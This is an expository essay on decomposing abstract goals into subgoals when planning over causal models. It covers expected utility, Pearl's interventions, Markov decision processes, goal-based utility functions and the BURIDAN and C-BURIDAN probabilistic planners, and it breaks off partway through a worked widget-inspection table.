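# Breaking Abstract Goals into Subgoals When Planning over Causal Models

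## Background: utilities, causal models and plans

Planning means choosing a course of action by predicting what different courses would lead to. An abstract goal is one that an agent could reach in many ways, but not by any single available action. For example, a person who wants to get out of debt looks for events that would make that more likely, such as a higher income or a lower interest rate on the loan, and then for events that would make those more likely. A higher income might come from a better-paid job, the job from a qualification, and the qualification from a course that starts in September. The person can fill in the enrolment form for that course today.

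Every link in that chain is a claim about cause and effect, and most are uncertain. The qualification may not lead to a job, and tuition adds to the debt. To judge whether enrolling is worthwhile, the person needs a measure of how good the possible results are, a model of what enrolling would change, and a way to describe a course of action that runs over several years. The measure comes from decision theory, the causal models from statistics, computer science and philosophy, and the formal descriptions of plans mostly from artificial intelligence and operations research.

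### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way things might be that the agent does not control but that affects the result. An outcome is a complete way things may turn out. Agents prefer some outcomes to others for their own sake, and prefer acts only for what the acts lead to. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average over the outcomes o:

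EU(A) = Σₒ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o supposing the agent does A. The theory's basic rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The entry's example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, although multiplying all of them by the same positive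 number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which choice is best. Similarly, the person in debt may rank "debt-free" above "still paying" above "bankrupt", but whether a risky scheme is worth trying also depends on how much worse bankruptcy is than the other two.

Decision theorists disagree about how to read P_A(o). Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability P(o | A), which is how likely the outcome is in light of the news that the agent does A. Causal decision theorists take each state's probability as it stands apart from the act, and combine it with what the act would bring about in that state:

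P_A(o) = Σₛ P(s) × P(o | A, s)

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which the evidential and causal calculations disagree. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there, so the evidential calculation favours it. The causal calculation favours taking both boxes, since the contents are already settled and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. The two calculations agree when the agent's acts are probabilistically independent of the states and a second, more technical condition holds. Independence often fails in ordinary life because people act on what they know about the state. A planner who learns from other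 people's behaviour has to allow for this, and can use causal models to do so.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal model consists of a graph of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and a rule that gives each variable's probabilities from its direct causes. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) uses an example with rain, a sprinkler and green grass. An arrow runs from rain to the sprinkler, because the weather influences whether someone turns it on, and arrows run from both to the grass. Rain and the sprinkler are the "parents" of the grass variable, and all variables downstream of a variable are its "descendants". Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the modeller adds soil moisture between the sprinkler and the grass, the sprinkler is no longer a direct cause of green grass.

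The graph makes it possible to break a large joint probability into small factors. For the lawn,

P(rain, sprinkler, green) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(green | rain, sprinkler)

and for any acyclic graph, meaning one in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. Any joint probability splits into factors in which each variable is conditional on all the earlier ones. The graph adds the claim that only the parents matter, so that once their values are known, the other earlier variables carry no further information. In the lawn example every earlier variable happens to be a parent and nothing drops out. In larger graphs the saving is considerable. A full probability table for 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,575 independent entries, while a graph in which no variable has more than three parents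 needs at most 160.

Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, justifies this factorisation by treating each variable as a fixed function of its parents and a random disturbance, with the disturbances independent of one another. An error in the graph, such as an omitted common cause, can make the disturbances dependent and the factorisation invalid.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat is cooked. With the knob at high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone instead sets the flame to low by other means, such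 as kerosene and a match, the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays high, because the intervention changes the flame's effects but not its causes.

Pearl's notation for such an intervention is do(X = x). Its effect on the factorisation is to remove one term. When X is set to x, the factor P(x | parents of X) drops out of the product, all the other factors stay as they were, and every combination in which X has some other value gets probability zero. On the lawn,

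P(rain, green | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(rain) × P(green | rain, sprinkler = on)

If people run the sprinkler mainly in dry weather, seeing it on is evidence that there has been no rain. Turning it on provides no evidence about rain, so P(rain) appears in the formula unchanged. Pearl makes the same point with a barometer, whose reading gives information about a coming storm unless someone has forced the needle to that position.

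Observing X and intervening on X sometimes lead to the same prediction about the variable of interest. Pearl's condition for this is that once X is known, the parents of X carry no further information about that variable. The condition always holds when X has no parents, and it fails in the typical case where something influences both X and the variable of interest.

The do-operator is also useful for planning because it covers combinations of actions. Pearl points out that if a decision theorist lists one probability distribution for action A and another for action B, those two distributions don't determine the effect of doing both, so every joint action needs its own entry. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which a planner could leave alone, force to "yes" or force to "no", there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A causal graph gives the distribution for every combination from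 the same 160 numbers or fewer, because each intervention only deletes factors.

### Why observed frequencies mislead a planner

A constructed example shows what goes wrong when a planner uses observational probabilities. Half of the patients with a disease have a severe case and half have a mild one. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild. Severity influences both treatment and recovery, and treatment also influences recovery.

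| Chance of recovery | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mild cases | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All patients, observed | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| All patients, under intervention | 0.725 | 0.575 |

The treatment helps in both groups, by 20 percentage points in severe cases and by 10 in mild ones. In the hospital's records, though, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, because severe cases are more likely to be treated. Among treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so the observed recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59. Among untreated patients, only 20% are severe cases, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.74.

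A planner who wants to know what would happen if everyone received the treatment should weight the two groups by their shares among all patients, since setting the treatment from outside does not change how severe anyone's illness is. This gives

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725

P(recovery | do(do not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.575

This is again the causal decision theorist's formula, with severity as the state. If recovery has utility 1 and failure to recover has utility 0, these probabilities are also the expected utilities. Treatment has an expected utility 0.15 higher than no treatment under intervention, but 0.15 lower if the observed rates are used instead. A planner who used the observed rates would therefore withhold a treatment that helps every group of patients.

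A randomised trial solves this problem by letting a coin flip decide who receives treatment, so that severity no longer influences it. In a large enough trial, the observed recovery rates would approach 0.725 and 0.575. Without a trial, the calculation depends on knowing the causal graph. It assumes that only severity influences both treatment and recovery, which the recovery figures alone cannot confirm. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field as the study of what interventions lead to, and includes the need for extra assumptions in its definition.

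The problem is harder for plans with several steps, which Pearl and Robins treat in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (1995). In their example, doctors give AIDS patients the drug bactrim at two times. The first dose depends on the patient's earlier history of PCP, an opportunistic infection, but that history is missing from the data used in the analysis. The second depends on the first dose and on whether PCP has appeared since. In this model, PCP does not itself affect survival, because doctors can treat it effectively, but it is a sign of the patient's underlying immune status, which does affect survival. Pearl and Robins want to estimate how likely a new patient is to survive under a plan that fixes both doses in advance.

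The usual remedy is to compare like with like, by splitting the patients into groups with the same values of the confounding variables (those that influence both the treatment and the result). Here the earlier history is missing from the data. PCP between the doses is in the data, but it is partly an effect of the first dose, and holding an effect of a treatment constant distorts the estimate of what the treatment does. Pearl and Robins show that for this graph the answer is nevertheless available from the recorded data:

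P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | z, x₁, x₂) × P(z | x₁)

In words, the formula averages two survival rates among patients who had both doses, one for those with PCP in between and one for those without, weighted by how often PCP follows the first dose. The unrecorded history does not bias the result because, in this graph, it affects survival only through the treatments. For other graphs there may be no such formula, and then no amount of data on the recorded variables could determine how good the plan is.

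### Plans, policies and Markov decision processes

The two fixed doses of bactrim are a plan in the strict sense, a sequence of steps that the agent settles in advance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may be in. Pearl and Robins also have an intermediate version, the conditional plan, in which each setting is a function of earlier observations. For the person in debt, "enrol, graduate, apply for the job" is a plan, and "apply whenever a suitable job comes up, and otherwise keep studying" is part of a policy.

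The treatment example shows how a policy can do better than a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose a recovery adds 1 to utility and each treatment subtracts 0.15. Treating everyone then yields 0.725 − 0.15 = 0.575, the same as treating no one. A doctor who can see how severe a case is does better by treating only severe cases, where treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.20, more than the 0.15 it subtracts. That policy yields 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.15) + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.60. It does better only because it responds to information about severity. When an agent knows the starting state and can predict the effects of every action with certainty, it has nothing new to learn while acting, and a fixed sequence can be as good as any policy.

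The standard model for choosing policies is the Markov decision process, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains for AI readers. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. States and actions have rewards and costs, and a horizon fixes how many steps count. A "state" here describes the whole system at one moment, including the parts the agent can change, so the term is broader than in the umbrella example. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. The value of a policy is the average value of the histories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities under the policy, which is its expected utility with whole histories as the outcomes.

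Boutilier and colleagues note that the transition probabilities, though usually written Pr(s′ | s, a), are not true conditional probabilities, because the model contains no probability that the agent will choose a. Each is the probability of reaching s′ from s if the agent does a, so it is a probability under intervention. Anyone who estimates these probabilities from records of other agents' behavior can therefore have the same problem as the planner with the hospital's records, if those agents responded to something the state description omits.

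When the agent can observe the state, it can find the best policy by working backward from the end. With no steps left, the value of a state is just its reward R(s). With t steps left, and leaving aside the cost of actions, the value is

V_t(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × V_{t−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Boutilier and colleagues work through a case with an office robot. Mail is waiting, the user has asked for coffee, and the robot has neither in hand. Fetching either item always succeeds, as does delivering the mail, but an attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. Each stage at which no mail is outstanding earns 1, and each stage at which no coffee request is outstanding earns 3.

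With two steps left, the robot can fetch one item and try once to deliver it. The mail is worth 1 and the coffee 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it should fetch the mail. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee instead. The mail is then worth 2, because the robot delivers it with a step to spare and collects the reward twice. The coffee is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, because success on the first attempt earns the reward twice and failure leaves time for another attempt. Holding the coffee earns no reward, so its value comes entirely from what the robot can do next, which depends on how much time remains.

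### Why an agent cannot search every sequence

The most direct way to find a good plan would be to calculate the expected utility of every sequence of actions, but the number of sequences grows too fast for this. An agent with 10 actions to choose from at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years.

Working backward avoids listing every sequence of actions, but it requires a value for every state, and the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no feature in the description. Thirty features give more than a billion states. Boutilier and colleagues also collect formal results on how hard planning can be. Even when the effect of every action is certain, planning time and the length of the shortest solution can both grow exponentially with the number of features and actions. When effects are uncertain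 and the agent receives no observations along the way, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan with the required chance of success exists. They stress that these are worst cases, and planners can do much better on problems with structure to exploit. A person who first settles on getting a better-paid job, and then looks only for ways to get one, exploits this kind of structure and has far fewer sequences to consider.

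## What an abstract goal tells a planner to prefer

A planner needs a number for every outcome to calculate expected utility, but people usually state what they want as a goal. The goal "get out of debt" separates outcomes in which the debt is gone from those in which it isn't. It doesn't specify how soon the debt must be cleared, what the person would give up to clear it, or whether clearing most of it is worth anything. The planner needs answers to these questions, or assumptions in their place, to rank plans.

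### End states, required probabilities and utilities

In classical AI planning, a goal is a set of acceptable end states. The planner starts from a known state and looks for actions that lead into the set. All plans that reach it are equally good. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) looked at 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 defined success this way. The definition is suitable when actions always work. When actions can fail, there may be no plan that is certain to succeed, and the set alone gives the planner no way to choose among plans that might.

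One remedy is to add a required probability. The planner C-BURIDAN, for example, accepts any plan whose chance of reaching the goal is above a chosen threshold. The other is to give a utility to each outcome, meaning the whole history of what happens as the agent carries out the plan, including the time and money it spends. A threshold puts no value on individual outcomes, so a planner that relies on one accepts all passing plans equally, regardless of the time and money they take, and rejects a plan that falls just short even if it takes very little of either.

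A constructed example shows how much these readings can differ. Reaching a goal is worth 100, and the agent incurs a plan's cost whether or not the plan succeeds. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs 50, while plan B succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs 5.

EU(A) = 0.95 × 100 − 50 = 45

EU(B) = 0.90 × 100 − 5 = 85

A planner that maximises the chance of success chooses A, and one that maximises expected utility chooses B. Both plans meet a success threshold of 0.90, only A meets 0.95, and neither meets 0.99. Plan A's extra 0.05 chance of success is worth 5 but costs 45, so the goal would have to be worth more than 900 for A to have the higher expected utility.

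### When the likeliest plan is also the best

The two calculations always agree if utility takes only two values, u_S for every success and a lower u_F for every failure. Writing P(G) for a plan's chance of success,

EU = P(G) × u_S + (1 − P(G)) × u_F = u_F + P(G) × (u_S − u_F)

so expected utility rises exactly as the chance of success does. Haddawy and Hanks had shown in earlier work that no other utility functions guarantee this agreement for every pair of plans.

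The plan most likely to achieve a goal may not have the highest expected utility, because some ways of succeeding are better than others, perhaps because they are cheaper. A plan that is certain to achieve the more expensive success has lower expected utility than one that achieves the cheaper success with probability close enough to 1 and otherwise fails. Differences among failures can matter in the same way. Someone who stakes everything on a lottery has some chance of being debt-free by Friday, while someone who keeps making payments may have none, but the lottery player will almost certainly go bankrupt. The constructed example includes both kinds of difference, since success and failure have utilities of 50 and −50 under plan A, and 95 and −5 under plan B.

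### Utilities built out of goals

An arbitrary utility function allows for all of these differences, but it is a poor guide to finding a plan. If a planner can only look up the value of finished histories, it has to construct whole plans and test them, with no indication of what to add or repair. A goal gives it something to match against the effects of actions. Haddawy and Hanks therefore build the utility function out of goals. In its simplest form, the utility of a history c is

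U(c) = Σᵢ kᵢ × Uᵢ(c) + k_r × U_R(c)

where Uᵢ measures how well the history satisfies goal i, U_R measures the resources it uses up or produces, and the weights k fix how much of one the agent would give up for another. The goals in the sum are top-level ones, which the agent pursues for their own sake (terminal goals), so a subgoal gets no term of its own.

The formula assumes that the agent's preferences about one goal don't depend on how the others turn out. This assumption is about value, so it can hold even when the goals are hard to achieve together. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of having a truck at the depot by noon and having it clean, when the only road there is muddy. These can still be separate goals, because each is worth something without the other. Having the truck fuelled and having it loaded by 7 a.m. are each useless alone, so the modeller should treat them as two parts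 of one goal.

To allow for partial satisfaction, the modeller ranks the possible results and gives each a value from 0 to 1. If the goal is to have a block on top of a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might be worth 0.7.

For a deadline, the modeller also gives each moment a weight. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, a truck should deliver tomatoes by a deadline, and deliveries more than 40 minutes late are worthless. After rescaling, a ton that arrives on time is worth 20, and each minute of delay takes off 0.5. Both of the plans they compare deliver two tons:

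- The first has a 50% chance of delivering both tons on time, worth 40, and a 50% chance of delivering one on time and one a minute late, worth 39.5. Its expected utility is 39.75.
- The second has a 40% chance of delivering both on time and a 60% chance of delivering both a minute late, worth 39. Its expected utility is 39.4.

The first plan would also be better under a strict deadline for both tons, by 50% to 40%. But with the weights its advantage is very small, so a modest saving in fuel could reverse the choice.

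The simple sum can fail when there is a target amount. If the warehouse needs 100 tons, the value of a delivery at 7 p.m. depends on whether the 100 tons have already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks solve this by counting only the tons delivered up to the target.

The goal then helps with the search. Haddawy and Hanks describe PYRRHUS, a planner that looks for the best plan rather than any plan that works, though only where the effects of actions are certain. It uses the goal to pick actions to insert, and it calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of each unfinished plan. If an unfinished plan's upper bound is below the value of a plan it has already found, PYRRHUS drops the unfinished plan. In tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, search rules written for ordinary goals generally sped up the search for the best plan even more than the search for any plan, because they quickly produced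 a good plan to compare others with. Finding the best plan was easier than finding any plan when every plan would miss the deadline, but harder when even the simplest plans met it, presumably because the plans were then less distinct.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, keep the all-or-nothing goal and interpret having one as preferring that a proposition be true rather than false, other things being equal. They conclude that goals alone are not enough to choose actions. Plans A and B, for example, differ in cost as well as in their chance of success, so other things are not equal and the goal alone doesn't determine which plan to prefer.

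### Trading success against cost where there are dead ends

When an agent is certain to reach its goal eventually, a planner can minimise the expected cost of getting there. This fails if there are dead ends, states from which the goal is out of reach, because an agent stuck in one could accumulate cost forever. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov et al., 2012) gives the example of an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm.

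Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, use the example of a person who wants to cross a river. The person can walk safely to a bridge 10,000 metres upstream, or walk part of the way and swim. Each attempt to swim forward carries a 20% chance that the current will move the swimmer one place closer to a deadly waterfall. Some planners choose the policy with the highest chance of success and consider cost only to break ties, so they would always choose the bridge. Freire and Delgado prove that this rule can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the chance of success. Another approach is to charge a fixed penalty for giving up, but for any penalty there are problems in which the planner still prefers the less reliable policy, so anyone who wants success to have priority has to choose the penalty separately for each problem.

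Their own criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), adds a bonus for success to a utility for cost. Chan (2026), in *Goal Decomposition for Probabilistic Planning*, a dissertation that uses the criterion to guide search, states it in this form:

U = u(C) + K_g × 1[goal reached]

Here C is the total cost of the history, u falls as cost rises, and the last factor is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If u always lies between U_min and U_max, and K_g is larger than U_max − U_min, then every successful history is better than every failed one.

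This priority among histories still leaves room for trade-offs among policies, which only make success more or less likely. Freire and Delgado show that a policy with success probability P′ can beat one with a higher probability P only if

P′ / P > K_g / (K_g + U_max − U_min)

The bound comes from comparing the worst case for the reliable policy, where it always incurs the highest possible cost, with the best case for the risky one, where its successes cost nothing. If the gap is 1 and K_g is above 89, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time beats one that succeeds 89% of the time, even if the first costs a thousand times as much. If K_g equals the gap, a policy that is certain to succeed could lose to one whose chance of success is only slightly above one half.

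Chan sets K_g = 1 and u(C) = e^(−C/10), so u falls from 1 towards 0 as costs rise. As a constructed example, suppose that a safe route always succeeds at a cost of 30, and that a risky route succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 5. When it fails, the agent is stuck and its costs grow without limit, so the utility is 0.

| | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| K_g = 1, nothing spent yet | 1.050 | 1.526 |
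| K_g = 20, nothing spent yet | 20.050 | 19.576 |
| K_g = 1, 30 already spent | 1.002 | 0.979 |

Raising K_g makes the safe route better. But an agent with K_g = 1 also switches to the safe route if it has already accumulated a cost of 30, even though the routes ahead are the same, because u is nearly flat by then and further cost barely changes it. The best action therefore depends on accumulated cost as well as on where the agent is, so Freire and Delgado add that cost to the description of the state. The switch makes sense if each further unit of cost really matters less to the agent; otherwise, the modeller has chosen the wrong u.

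In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) derive a formula for a reward large enough that a planner maximising utility will also meet a required probability of reaching the goal. A user who finds it easier to say "at least 95%" than to put a value on success can choose that threshold and use the formula to find the reward.

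### Pollock's objection to ranking plans singly

All of these methods compare plans by their expected utilities. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, argues that outside small, closed problems there is usually no best plan to find. He agrees that agents should evaluate plans rather than single actions. For example, if carrying a ton of gold and a ton of silver together could break a truck's springs, two trips may be best, and an agent that compared single trips would miss this. But plans have no natural boundaries. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and office 1 is easier to reach. The plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" may have a higher expected value than "deliver to office 1", because recharging is valuable too. "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is better still, but some further addition to the office 2 plan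 will beat that. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can never adopt one.

Banning combined plans would not help, because the two trips with gold and silver are also a combined plan. A plan that covered every situation for the rest of the agent's existence could not be extended, but no agent could construct one because there are far too many situations.

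Pollock proposes that the agent keep a master plan M, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It should make a change C to the master plan if the change has positive marginal expected value:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with C) − EV(M)

He calls this "locally global planning". A change can delete some plans and add others. For example, a driver who finds a cheaper petrol station drops the plan to fill up at the first one.

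This approach can change the choice between plans A and B. Suppose the agent has already adopted an errand worth 70 that needs its car, and plan B would tie up the car all day. Adding plan A raises the value of the master plan from 70 to 115, a gain of 45. Plan B would have to replace the errand, which raises the value only to 85, a gain of 15. Plan A is then the better choice, although on its own it is worth 40 less than plan B.

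A defender of the standard method can reply that a best policy does exist when the actions, rewards and time horizon are fixed, as in a Markov decision process. Pollock accepts this for what he calls toy problems, but notes that the best policy for a larger problem may not contain the best policy for a smaller problem within it. He does not reject expected utility itself, since he uses it to rank master plans.

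A weakness of Pollock's own rule is that it accepts any improvement, so what the agent ends up doing can depend on which plans it thinks of first. He answers that the agent always adopts plans provisionally and should switch when it finds a better one. This works only if the agent finds the better plan, which may require thinking of several changes at once. To keep the search manageable, he assumes that the value of combined plans is normally the sum of their separate values, unless the agent has a specific reason to expect interference. He calls this part of the theory tentative.

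### Ngo's goal-models

Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, doubts that a utility function is the right description of a goal. He suggests that a goal is more like a model of the world as the agent wants it to be. Utility functions are "global but shallow" because they score every possible world, usually by simple features such as people's welfare, while goal-models are "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may have no meaningful score for a different cathedral and no view on how to trade a chance of one against a chance of another. The architect keeps moving towards the ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate".

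One reply is that an architect choosing between an ambitious design that may never be finished and a safer one is making that comparison, whether or not it feels meaningful. A commenter on Ngo's post adds that a preference ordering can sometimes be derived from a goal-model, at least over the limited range of cases in which the agent has to act. Ngo applies the steering analogy only to agents that are already close to their goals. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far away to steer, and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. The person in debt is in much the same position.

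Another problem is how an agent would get from a goal-model to an action. Some systems take a model of how agents behave, condition it on the goal having been reached, and do whatever the model predicts. Another commenter points out that this method ignores causality and doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the goal. In the hospital example from the previous section, only 44% of the patients who recover have had the treatment, even though it helps both severe and mild cases. A planner that conditioned on recovery and copied what was done for those patients would therefore withhold the treatment 56% of the time.

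## Subgoals as events that raise the probability of success

The person in debt worked backward from a broad goal to filling in an enrolment form today. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, turned this procedure into a program called BURIDAN. Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, extended it to C-BURIDAN, which can also make plans that gather information and use it to choose later actions. Both programs take as input the probabilities of the possible starting states, a goal, a list of available actions, and a required probability of success. A plan either achieves the whole goal or fails, and neither program takes a plan's cost into account.

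### What counts as a subgoal

BURIDAN describes an action by its possible consequences. Each consequence has a trigger (the conditions under which it can occur), a probability of occurring when those conditions hold, and a set of changes it makes to the world. In Kushmerick and colleagues' main example, a robot has to pick up a block with a gripper that may be wet. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 if the gripper is dry and 0.5 if it is wet. A failed attempt changes nothing. BURIDAN's probabilities, like the transition probabilities in a Markov decision process, are probabilities under intervention.

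A pair ⟨p, S⟩, where p is a proposition and S is a step in the plan, is a subgoal if making p more likely at the time of S might make the plan more likely to succeed. The definition includes the step because a proposition may help only at certain times. For example, a dry gripper helps the robot when it reaches for the block, but not afterwards.

At the start, the robot's only subgoal is ⟨holding the block, end of the plan⟩. Only a pickup can bring this about, so BURIDAN adds a pickup step. It relies on the consequence in which a dry gripper picks up the block, and the trigger of that consequence gives it a new subgoal, ⟨gripper dry, pickup⟩. The gripper is dry at the start with probability 0.7, so the plan succeeds with probability

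0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

If the required probability is 0.9, BURIDAN has to do better. It can support the new subgoal by adding a step that dries a wet gripper 80% of the time. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the plan succeeds with probability

0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923

If drying the gripper required a towel, having a towel would become a subgoal at the drying step, and BURIDAN would look for ways to get one. The chain of subgoals ends when the starting state, or an action with no conditions, makes the latest subgoal likely enough.

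### How BURIDAN builds a plan

BURIDAN begins with a null plan, which has two dummy steps and nothing between them. The first step stands for the starting state, and its consequences are the possible ways things might be at the start. The last step stands for the goal, and its trigger is the list of propositions that the goal requires. BURIDAN then alternates between two operations:

1. **Assessment.** It calculates the probability that the current plan achieves the goal. If this is at least the required probability, it returns the plan.
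2. **Refinement.** Otherwise, it makes a change that might raise the probability, by supporting a subgoal or removing a threat. If no change is possible, it reports failure.

To support ⟨p, S⟩, BURIDAN picks a consequence that makes p true, from a step already in the plan or a new one, and places that step before S. It also records a causal link to show that this consequence is there to make p true for S. Any step that could come between these two steps and make p false is a threat to the link. BURIDAN can remove a threat by moving the threatening step before the step that makes p true, or after S.

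Sometimes neither move is possible. In a longer version of the example, the robot must end up holding a painted block with a clean gripper. The gripper starts clean and must end clean, so the painting must happen in between. Painting always dirties the gripper if the robot is holding the block, and 10% of the time if it isn't. BURIDAN handles this by "confrontation", which means trying to bring about a harmless consequence of the threatening step. Not holding the block becomes a subgoal at the painting step, so the robot paints the block before picking it up. If the robot also dries the gripper, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.923 = 0.831. A planner can therefore adopt a subgoal either because it would help directly or because it would make harm less likely.

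A planner that adds steps only for the sake of subgoals might seem likely to miss some good plans. Kushmerick and colleagues prove that BURIDAN doesn't, provided that it searches through all the choices open to it. It can find any action sequence that meets the required probability and would fall short if any action were removed. Their argument considers an action that would make some later step's conditions more likely if the agent did it first. There are three ways it could do this, and each gives BURIDAN a reason to add it:

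- It makes one of the conditions true itself, so it directly supports an existing subgoal.
- It makes a helpful consequence of another step more likely, so it supports a subgoal that BURIDAN adopts when it links to that consequence.
- It makes a harmful consequence less likely, so it supports a subgoal that BURIDAN adopts when it confronts the threat.

They also prove that BURIDAN is sound, meaning it never returns a plan whose probability of success is below the required threshold. Both proofs rely on the model's probabilities being correct.

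Classical planners must achieve every condition on their list before they have a solution. BURIDAN can stop while some subgoals have no support, and it would return the empty plan if the required probability were zero. Its subgoals are therefore weaker than landmarks, which are conditions that hold at some time in every successful execution.

### The widget example without inspection

Draper and colleagues give the example of a robot that must paint a widget, process it and notify its supervisor. Processing means shipping the widget if it is sound and rejecting it if it is flawed. The widget is both flawed and blemished with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.7. The robot can't detect a flaw directly. Painting works 95% of the time, but has no effect on a widget the robot has already processed. The required probability of success is 0.8.

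A planner that can't use information builds its first complete plan in eight refinements. It starts with three subgoals: at the end of the plan, the widget must be painted, the widget must be processed, and the supervisor must know.

| Refinement | New subgoals |
|---|---|
| Add "paint" to get the widget painted | Unprocessed at "paint" |
| Link this subgoal to the starting state | None |
| Add "ship" to get the widget processed | Not flawed at "ship"; unprocessed at "ship" |
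| Link "not flawed" to the starting state | None |
| Link "unprocessed" to the starting state | None |
| Put "paint" before "ship", because shipping first would stop the paint from working | None |
| Add "notify" to inform the supervisor | Processed at "notify" |
| Link this subgoal to "ship" | None |

The plan is to paint the widget, ship it and notify the supervisor. It succeeds if the widget is sound and the paint works, which has probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

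The robot can improve on this by painting more than once. If each attempt fails independently of the others, n attempts give a success probability of

0.7 × (1 − 0.05ⁿ)

This is about 0.698 for two attempts and 0.6999 for three. It approaches 0.7 but never reaches it, because a plan that always ships fails whenever the widget is flawed.

The natural next refinement, adding "reject" as further support for getting the widget processed, creates two threats. "Ship" and "reject" both need an unprocessed widget, and each can leave it processed, so each threatens the other's link to the starting state. Ordering the steps removes only one threat. Confrontation doesn't help either, because it would require the widget to be both flawed and sound.

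The ceiling of 0.7 depends on a rule that it is an error to ship or reject a widget that has already been processed. Draper and colleagues include this rule in their full version but leave it out of the simplified example, mentioning it only in a footnote. In the simplified example, processing a widget the wrong way has no effect, so a robot could ship every widget and then reject it. One of the two steps would always be the right one, and the probability of success would be 0.95.

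### Inspecting before painting

The robot can also inspect the widget for blemishes. If the widget is blemished, the sensor reports "bad" 90% of the time and "ok" the other 10%. If it isn't blemished, the sensor always reports "ok".

C-BURIDAN resolves the conflict between shipping and rejecting by adding an inspection before both steps and giving each step a context, the set of reports after which the robot should carry it out. "Ship" gets the context "ok" and "reject" gets "bad". The robot will never do both, so neither step threatens the other any longer. Draper, Hanks and Weld call this method "branching" in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*. The plan is now to inspect the widget, paint it, ship it if the report was "ok" or reject it if the report was "bad", and then notify the supervisor.

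| Widget | Report | Probability | Robot's choice | Right choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | "ok" | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | Ship | Yes |
| Flawed | "bad" | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | Reject | Yes |
| Flawed | "ok" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | Ship | No |

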